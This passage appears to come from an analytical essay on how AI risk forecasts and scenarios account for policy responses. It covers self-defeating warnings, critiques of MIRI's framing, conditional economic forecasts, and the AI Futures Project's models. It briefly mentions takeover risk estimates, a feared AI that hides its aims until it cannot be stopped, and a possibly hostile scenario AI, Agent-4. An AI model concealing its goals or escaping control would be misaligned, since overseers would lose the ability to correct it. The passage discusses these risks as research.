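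In this case a forecaster could find the answer by trial and error, since further corrections give 35%, then 36%, and settle there. If people react more strongly, trial and error fails. If the actual risk is 0.9 − 1.2r, for example, publishing 50% makes it 30%, publishing 30% makes it 54%, and publishing 54% makes it 25%. Each correction is larger than the last, although a forecast of 41% would have been correct.

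### What the proof requires

Political responses often have thresholds, which break the condition of continuity. Suppose governments act decisively only if the published risk is at least 40%. The actual risk is 10% if they act and 50% if they don't. No published figure can be accurate, because anything under 40% is too low and anything from 40% up is too high. Uncertainty about the threshold can restore a solution. If the forecaster knows only that it lies somewhere between 30% and 50%, with every value equally likely, a forecast of about 37% is correct on average, although the actual risk will still be either 10% or 50%.

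The forecaster also has to know R, including how many people will believe the prediction. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent and adds that forecasters may never find the correct figure even if it exists. This is a serious difficulty for AI forecasts because nobody has a record of how societies respond to warnings about superintelligence, and the disaster could happen only once. A central bank, by contrast, can observe how markets react to its forecasts and adjust the next one.

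Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct public prediction exists in principle. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

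*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) concerns forecasters whose predictions guide a policymaker. If they know exactly how the policymaker will react, they can fully correct for the reaction and remain unbiased. If they are uncertain, the forecast that minimises their expected squared error is generally biased. In the example of the published risk, suppose the reaction is equally likely to be zero or twice as strong as before, so that the actual risk is either 0.5 or 0.5 − 0.8r. The forecaster minimises the expected squared error by publishing about 33%, although the actual risk will then average about 37%. Publishing a lower figure narrows the gap between the two possible risks, which reduces the expected squared error by more than the bias adds.

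An exaggerated forecast can make the world safer than the most accurate one. In the first example, publishing 100% would cut the actual risk to 10%, so a campaigner who cares only about safety has a reason to exaggerate. The benefit would last only as long as people believed the figures. If they discovered the exaggeration and halved their reaction, a later forecast of 50% would reduce the risk only to 40%. An honest campaigner can do better by publishing 50% explicitly as the risk if nobody reacts, which is true and may still alarm people enough to act.

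### Warnings that speed up a race

A warning can also help bring about what it describes. In Merton's example, the leaders of two nations believe that war is "inevitable", and each nation arms in response to the other until the expectation of war helps cause it. Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, see a similar danger in the belief that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. They trace the point to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the advantage of building superintelligence first would drive people to compete for it. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

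Moore's Law is a well-known example of a forecast of fast technological progress that helped to produce that progress. Sarma and colleagues describe how it began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule for the industry. Companies used it as the baseline for their shared plans, and each knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the schedule. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Most people were pleased with the result.

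A self-fulfilling warning raises the risk it describes, the reverse of the earlier example. Suppose a published risk r leads to an actual risk of 0.3 + 0.4r, because alarm makes each side hurry. If a forecaster publishes 50%, the actual risk will be 50%, although it would have been 30% if nobody had worried. Merton observed that the prophet will then cite events as proof of having been right all along.

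How far this applies to AI warnings depends on which part of the message leaders believe. People who warn about AI typically claim both that it will soon bring decisive power and that its makers may lose control of it. Only the second claim gives a leader a reason to hold back. Fisher and Severini do not measure how much warnings have added to the competition that profit and military rivalry would have produced anyway. It is plausible that warnings add to it, which gives advocates a reason to make the loss of control at least as prominent as the speed of progress.

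### The charge of inevitability

Other critics say that the default makes AI's future look fixed. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text from each of three camps: a statement by MIRI, a techno-optimist manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised groups. The paper calls MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" because MIRI presents human extinction or disempowerment as virtually certain without drastic action.

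MIRI thinks that governments can still prevent the outcome, so "fatalistic" is the wrong word for its position. A fatalist thinks that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI leaves a narrow opening for intervention. They also find the same pattern in the other two camps, each of which treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. Andreessen's remedy is free markets, and DAIR's is organised resistance from below. Anyone who recommends a policy has to say that things would go worse without it, so the pattern alone cannot count for much against any of them.

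Oldenburg and Papyshev's objection to an all-or-nothing choice is stronger. MIRI presents a worldwide ability to halt AI as the only effective remedy, and a reader who accepts this has little reason to care about modest laws. But governments may pass only modest laws, and in the three-response example a partial response cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%. Barnett and Scher, writing for MIRI, are less rigid than the text that Oldenburg and Papyshev studied. They list research questions about light-touch measures, such as transparency rules and better security, even though they consider a light-touch world extremely unsafe.

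Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer a pragmatic approach in which regulators monitor AI continuously and adapt their rules to what they find. This works well for harms that officials can see and reverse, such as a biased hiring tool. It works poorly against MIRI's main fear, an AI that hides its aims until nobody can stop it, because new rules would then come too late. Oldenburg and Papyshev also do not settle how such narratives reach policymakers, so their claim that the narratives narrow the choice of policies remains a plausible hypothesis.

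### Fear, resignation and lost credibility

Albergotti writes in Semafor that the AI safety movement has so far used fear to motivate people, and wonders whether a more optimistic message about prosperity would work better. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A was meant as careful analysis and that more skilful communicators might build something inspiring on it. He told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a respectable position for an analyst, but a group that wants a US-China treaty also has to care about how people react to its words.

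*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, warns that a trusted but gloomy forecast could cause panic or the resigned view that "if failure is fated, effort is pointless". Palacio-Vera's model suggests who might give up by distinguishing "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as most others. A hermit who hears that nobody is responding to AI may step in, because the common good is in danger. A tracker who hears the same message will probably stay out. Countries that would sign a treaty only if their rivals did are trackers, so telling them that the world is doing nothing could help prolong the inaction. Neither work measures how people react to warnings about AI.

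Forecasters also lose credibility if the default they describe doesn't happen, which is a risk for *AI 2027* because its title contains a date. Sarma and colleagues record that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. They call such revisions healthy because forecasters should follow the evidence, but someone who remembers only the title may see a failed prediction. *Save 2050* adds that repeated failures quickly exhaust the public's trust, even when a prediction failed because people acted on it.

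When a forecast fails, forecasters can't always tell the public whether it was wrong or whether people prevented the outcome by reacting to it. If no disaster happens, they can say that their warning worked, just as Merton's prophet can cite a disaster that the prophecy caused as proof that it was right. That claim needs evidence that people reacted and that their reaction changed the outcome. For *AI 2027* this evidence is mostly missing so far, because the responses of 2025 and 2026 had no visible effect on frontier research. If superintelligence does not arrive by the end of 2027, the most likely explanation will be that the forecast of technical progress was too fast. After 2028, when limits on data centres could begin to matter, it will be harder to tell whether the forecast was too fast or the reaction to it slowed progress.

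### Arguing from a middle forecast

Climate researchers have debated whether a case for urgency needs an extreme default. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. They wrote that no longer treating the worst case as the expected one "does not make climate action less urgent". Hausfather and colleagues repeated this in 2026, and called the 2.8°C of warming expected under current policies far from acceptable. The uncertainty range for that estimate is 2.1°C to 3.7°C, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more.

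The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, pointed to a political drawback of lower baselines. Ted Nordhaus, the founder of the institute that had published Hausfather's 2019 piece on 3°C of warming, relied on that piece in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mann describes as highly dismissive of rapid emission cuts. Opponents of a policy can use a lower baseline to support their case, but they can also use an exaggerated one, as President Trump's attack on RCP8.5 showed. Neither episode shows how many readers changed their minds, so the two do not settle which baseline is politically safer.

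Advocates of urgency about AI can also start from a middle forecast, but they need a different argument from the one used for climate, where the expected path does serious damage. In the three-response example, the most likely path is a partial response, which ends without disaster 80% of the time. An advocate who starts there cannot say that the world is heading for catastrophe, and has to argue instead that a 20% chance of disaster is enough to justify action, just as people insure their homes without expecting them to burn down.

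That is enough for many purposes. A sceptic might think every chance of disaster in the example is ten times too high. The overall risk would then be 2.15%, and a guaranteed strong response would lower it by 1.65 percentage points. With 8 billion lives at stake, that would still mean 132 million fewer expected deaths.

The choice of baseline matters more when the response has serious drawbacks. Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt, and those benefits could include life-saving medicines. In the original example, a guaranteed strong response removes 45 points of risk compared with no response, but only 16.5 points compared with the middle forecast. If someone considers the drawbacks of a long halt as bad as adding 5 points to the chance of disaster, the halt is worthwhile on either baseline. If they consider them as bad as adding 30 points, it is worthwhile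 only on the no-intervention baseline, and the advocate's case depends on assuming that nobody else would respond.

Someone with a middle forecast can defend preparing for a halt more easily than halting immediately. Barnett and Scher argue that the "Off Switch" they want governments to build before any halt would also help against terrorism and other threats, so it should appeal to people who doubt that AI will escape control. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware for verifying a deal with China at less than ten billion dollars, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres. A drawback is that whoever operates such a system would have great power over the world's computing. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of locking in a bad regime under a halt as medium.

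## Ways to state what a scenario assumes about policy

Readers often mistake a no-intervention scenario for a forecast because its author hasn't told them how much law, protest and caution it includes. Authors can state this in several ways, most of which forecasters have tried on AI since 2023. Each has a drawback, usually extra length or numbers that look more exact than they are.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts side by side

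The simplest remedy is to publish a conditional forecast next to the unconditional one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this for the American economy. The study comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. It surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records, and the general public.

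In every group the median respondent expects the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Respondents also made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. If that happens, the experts expect growth of around 4% a year, and economists alone expect 3.5%. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

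Karger and colleagues told respondents that the three cases describe what AI can do and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. Each respondent decided how much delay to expect, so these forecasts do not hold policy fixed. Economists named policy responses among their reasons for expecting growth close to past trends, so the 2.5% figure includes an unknown amount of societal response.

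The rapid case assumes that companies will have developed AI with the capabilities it describes by 2030. Its forecast can therefore reflect rules that slow the use of AI in hospitals or offices, but not rules that would have prevented that development. This means the 4% figure doesn't measure how likely governments are to slow development.

In a separate set of questions about policy, respondents estimated how much each of six proposals would change growth and employment, both in general and in the rapid case, and said whether they supported it. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. These three measures would help workers cope with AI but would not restrain it.

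Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Some of that disagreement could be political. Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI would bring 5% growth without new restrictions and 2.5% with them. If one puts the chance of restrictions at 20% and the other at 60%, their forecasts are

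0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 4.5% and 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 3.5%.

Two respondents can appear to disagree about economics by a full percentage point when they disagree only about what governments will do. Asking each of them for a forecast under each policy would reveal this, but it would make the survey much longer. A survey that covers four economic variables at two dates under three levels of AI progress requires 24 conditional forecasts from each respondent. Adding three levels of policy would raise that to 72.

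An economic model can let users choose which policy to assume. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, has an interactive version in which users can combine technical assumptions with policy interventions and see the simulated result. Users know exactly which policy they assumed, but they get no estimate of how likely that policy is.

### Forecasting the policies and their effects

Forecasters have to supply any estimate of how likely a policy is. In 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause on advanced AI. About 20 forecasters and specialists attended. One policy they considered was an "API restriction", which would prevent language models from calling themselves through the interface that other programs use. They worried that AI agents could use such calls to improve their own software repeatedly.

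They gave the restriction a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. They put the chance of this kind of self-improvement at 90% without the restriction and 67% with it. Together the three figures give an unconditional forecast:

0.93 × 90% + 0.07 × 67% ≈ 88%.

Here the no-intervention figure of 90% is less than two points above the overall forecast, because the participants thought the policy was very unlikely. A campaign that raised the chance of the restriction from 7% to 17% would lower the overall risk by 2.3 points.

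That calculation assumes the restriction causes the whole difference between 90% and 67%. If governments adopt it mainly in unusually dangerous worlds, it does more good than the difference suggests. Scott Alexander avoids this problem in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 15% chance that negotiations with China would produce a well-designed pause if the US decided today that it wanted one. He adds that he is imagining the US simply changing its mind, not the crisis-filled worlds where it would be most likely to do so.

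The workshop's participants also put the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 at 10% without a "moderate AI catastrophe" and 30% with one. They counted a catastrophe as moderate if it led a senior official of one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern in public. Careful judges could disagree about whether this definition covers, for example, the outages of November 2026, after which an American cabinet member publicly raised the possibility that superintelligence was to blame.

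A question about AI policy must also specify whether a rule only has to be adopted by the deadline or must still be in force then. The participants gave a 15% chance that the government would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, only months after the workshop, but the order lasted only until January 2025. Even if adoption alone counts, this one case doesn't discredit a 15% forecast.

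Figures like 7% also look more exact than they are. Only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no set of resolved forecasts for checking the accuracy of AI forecasters. A range such as "5% to 15%" would often represent the uncertainty better, although it complicates later calculations.

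Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, treats political will as the main variable and describes five levels of effort. At the highest level, countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety, and the estimated risk of an AI takeover is 7%. At the lowest, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and the estimated risk is 75%. Eli Lifland later estimated the risk under a plan of international cooperation at 28%, far above Greenblatt's 7%. The two figures may not be comparable, because Lifland assumes only that the US attempts the plan, and an attempt can fail. Forecasters should therefore state whether their estimates assume that a government tries a policy or that the policy succeeds.

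It can also be easier to forecast a policy's effect than its text. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) assumes that a pause on large data centres would make AI progress five times slower than it would be without regulation, and doesn't try to predict how governments would enforce the pause. Applied to METR's figures, this would increase the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 3.6 months to 18. After a year, the longest task would have grown from 27 hours to about 43, instead of about 270. The assumption is easy to understand and change, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether any real pause would work that well.

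### How much of a forecast rests on regulation

Forecasters who publish a single estimate can still say how much of it depends on regulation. Alexander does this for what he calls the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He thinks regulation accounts for much of the chance that it is longer than three years, and almost all of the chance that it is longer than ten.

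This means that nearly half of Alexander's forecast rests on laws and licensing, so someone who expects governments to leave AI alone can see which part of the estimate to change. Giving regulation that much weight also fits poorly with how he reaches his ten-year midpoint. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and shortens the time because AI has spread faster so far. Regulation was not the main obstacle to the personal computer, so its history suggests that organisations can take more than ten years to adopt a useful machine even without legal barriers.

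The words "responsible for" are ambiguous when there are several causes. Suppose the 50% chance of a gap longer than ten years consists of 20 points in which only regulation causes the delay, 25 points in which regulation and slow organisations would each be enough to cause it, and 5 points in which only slow organisations do. Regulation is then a cause in 45 of the 50 points, but without it the chance would fall only to 30%, because slow organisations would still cause a long delay. A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by also estimating the chance with no new regulation.

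Alexander gives two such numbers for lab restraint. If companies took only the care that ordinary business incentives encourage, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop would want to eliminate humanity. At the companies' current level of effort, he puts the chance at 20%. A reader who thinks competition will erode that effort can raise the 20% estimate toward 50%.

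### A model with no variable for policy

The AI Futures Project's quantitative model of December 2025 shows what happens when a forecast has no place for policy. The model estimates when AI will automate coding and then AI research, and it works as a loop. The central quantity is "effective compute", written

E = C × S,

where C is the computing power used for training and S is the efficiency of the software. As E rises, AI does more of the coding and becomes better at choosing experiments, an ability the project calls "research taste". Better research raises S, which raises E again. The model estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to replace human programmers by extending METR's trend in task length. A reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong version of the announcement, lists compute, labour and research taste as the main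 ingredients. None of them is a law, a treaty or a company's decision to wait.

A user could still represent some policies through the model's inputs. A limit on data centres would reduce C. It would also slow the growth of S, because in the model the same computing stock supplies experiments and automated programmers. For a sense of scale, when the project lowered its projections for computing power and staff, its median date for a superhuman coder moved about a year later. A ban on AI that improves itself would be harder to represent, because it would remove the model's central feedback loop.

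The model's developers also adjust its results by judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo considers problems with METR's trend, the growth of AI revenue, a recent speed-up in benchmarks, and private information. He doesn't mention government action there. He keeps the model's median date but widens the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050. The LessWrong version has the same two percentages but puts the median a year later, in 2030. Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

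Readers can't tell whether the 6% includes worlds in which governments banned AGI or only worlds in which the technology proved too hard. The timelines forecast that the project published to support *AI 2027* was clearer, because it explicitly assumed no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. With a similar sentence in the new announcement, readers would know whether to add their own estimate of policy delays or whether Kokotajlo's range already includes them.

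### Ranking a scenario without a database

Climate researchers could place RCP8.5 at about the 90th percentile of no-policy baselines because they had a large database of them. AI researchers have no similar database. The Centre for Future Generations cites the IPCC's storylines as a model for its own work, but AI scenarios have no common measure to rank them by. The British scenarios score capability from 1 to 5, the OECD uses the length of software tasks, Korinek uses wages and growth, and *AI 2027* uses dates. Even if someone collected all the scenarios, a 90th percentile would be very unreliable, because there are only a few dozen and many are by people who read one another's work.

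A model that runs thousands of simulations offers a partial substitute. When the AI Futures Project compared its new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, it estimated a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the older model's median date of January 2027, and a 38% chance that the step from there to superintelligence would be as fast as in the older model. By the project's estimates at the end of 2025, the start of the *AI 2027* story was therefore near the fast end of the range, while its later pace was less unusual.

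The chance of both is higher than the roughly 3% that multiplying the two figures would give, because fast early progress and a fast finish tend to occur together in the model. Self-improvement is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. All these percentages describe one group's beliefs about technology and don't show where the story's politics would rank.

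### What "current policy" means for AI

A current-policy scenario needs a list of the policies in force. Climate modellers could base their 2026 "Medium" scenario on 2025 policies because carbon taxes and fuel standards usually last for years, but American AI policy can change completely within weeks.

Under the usual rule, current-policy scenarios written only two weeks apart can describe very different futures. On 15 June 2026, an 18-day ban was keeping Anthropic's best models offline. A scenario written that day would have assumed that the ban continued to 2030, while one written on 1 July, the day after the ban ended, would have left it out.

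If a scenario assumes that a voluntary policy stays in place, such as the federal review scheme of June 2026, its author has to forecast separately how many companies will take part. Practice can also become stricter than the written policy, as it did after the dispute over Fable.

A scenario that assumes "current policy" can be ambiguous even when that policy is binding law, because the law may be open to more than one reading. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the effect of this duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined. Under a narrow definition, officials could learn very little about dangerous models, while a broad one could give them early warning.

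An author can make most of these assumptions clear by giving a date, naming the governments covered, and listing the rules. Naming the governments matters because a scenario may leave out only one government's actions, as the Government Office for Science does with the UK's. Emergency orders should expire in the scenario unless a law has made them permanent, and temporary measures should end according to their terms. The author should also state whether companies keep their present safeguards, since a company can drop them without a change in the law.

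### Current policy, rollback and stronger policy

Readers may treat a single scenario as the future. Writing three scenarios with the same technology but different policies makes the policy assumptions hard to miss. The table shows one possible set, starting from the American and European rules of early December 2026.

| Area | Current policy | Rollback | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review before release | Stays voluntary | The president ends it | Congress makes it compulsory |
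| State laws on frontier models | Stay in force | Congress overrides them | Congress extends them to the whole country |
| Texas halt on data centres | Ends when the audits are complete | Ends at once | Becomes a lasting limit |
| EU reporting of serious incidents | Continues under the present definition | The EU repeals it | The EU adopts a broad definition and enforces it |
| AI that improves itself | No specific rule | No specific rule | Congress bans it |
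| Companies' own safeguards | Stay as they are | Companies weaken them to compete | Outside auditors check them |

The rollback column describes a different world from one that never had any policy. In the climate case, a rollback would be milder, because solar panels would stay cheap. In AI it could be worse. *AI 2040* acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, that if its deal between the US and China collapsed, the race that followed would be "much faster and more dangerous" than if the deal had never existed. Kokotajlo's comments on the December model suggest one reason. If AI takes longer to arrive, he expects large amounts of computing power to have accumulated by then, and companies could use all of it at once. A rollback scenario for AI should therefore specify when the policy ends and what has accumulated by that point, since repealing a weak rule in 2027 might change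 little but ending a strict one in 2035 could be disastrous.

The stronger-policy scenario has to explain how the policy comes about. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked the project to at least list its political assumptions. One assumption is that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, whereas the reader thinks most politicians see them as unrelated. Such a list would take half a page and would let sceptics object to a specific assumption.

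A scenario used to argue for a policy also has to show that the policy changes the outcome. The AI Futures Project suggests inserting a proposed law, such as one making AI companies liable for harm, into one's default picture of the future and seeing what happens. In the project's own scenario, the AI company OpenBrain eventually has to choose between keeping Agent-4, a possibly hostile AI, and losing its lead to China. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Supporters of liability can reply that it would help in other futures, such as one in which criminals misuse a public model. The project accepts this reply but asks them to say how likely those futures are.

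Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who expect society to muddle through should write that story down too. A current-policy scenario is a good way to do this because the writer has to decide what happens when a voluntary review finds a dangerous model, or after the Texas audits end. If existing rules are enough, the story should show how they prevent harm.

### Length, false confidence and anchoring

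A busy official who is given three scenarios may read only the first. The AI Futures Project recommends a short list of the main ideas alongside any scenario and says that even a one-page story is better than none. Probabilities are also awkward inside a story, as in the project's example, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Such numbers can go in footnotes or supplements, but many readers will skip those.

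Detail can also mislead the author, who after months of work on a story may become more confident in it while still being confused about the parts they glossed over. The project considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Adding a second and a third scenario reduces this risk, but many readers will then assume that the middle one is the forecast. The designers of the climate scenario "Medium" warned against this mistake.

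The easiest way to keep a scenario from being misread is to give it a label that stays with it when someone copies a chart or a paragraph. Here is an example with an invented probability: "Keeps the AI laws of the US, the EU and China as of 5 December 2026 and assumes that companies maintain their present safeguards. We think there is a 10% chance that policy will change this little by 2030." The percentage would be rough, but readers would know that the authors expect policy to change more than the scenario assumes.
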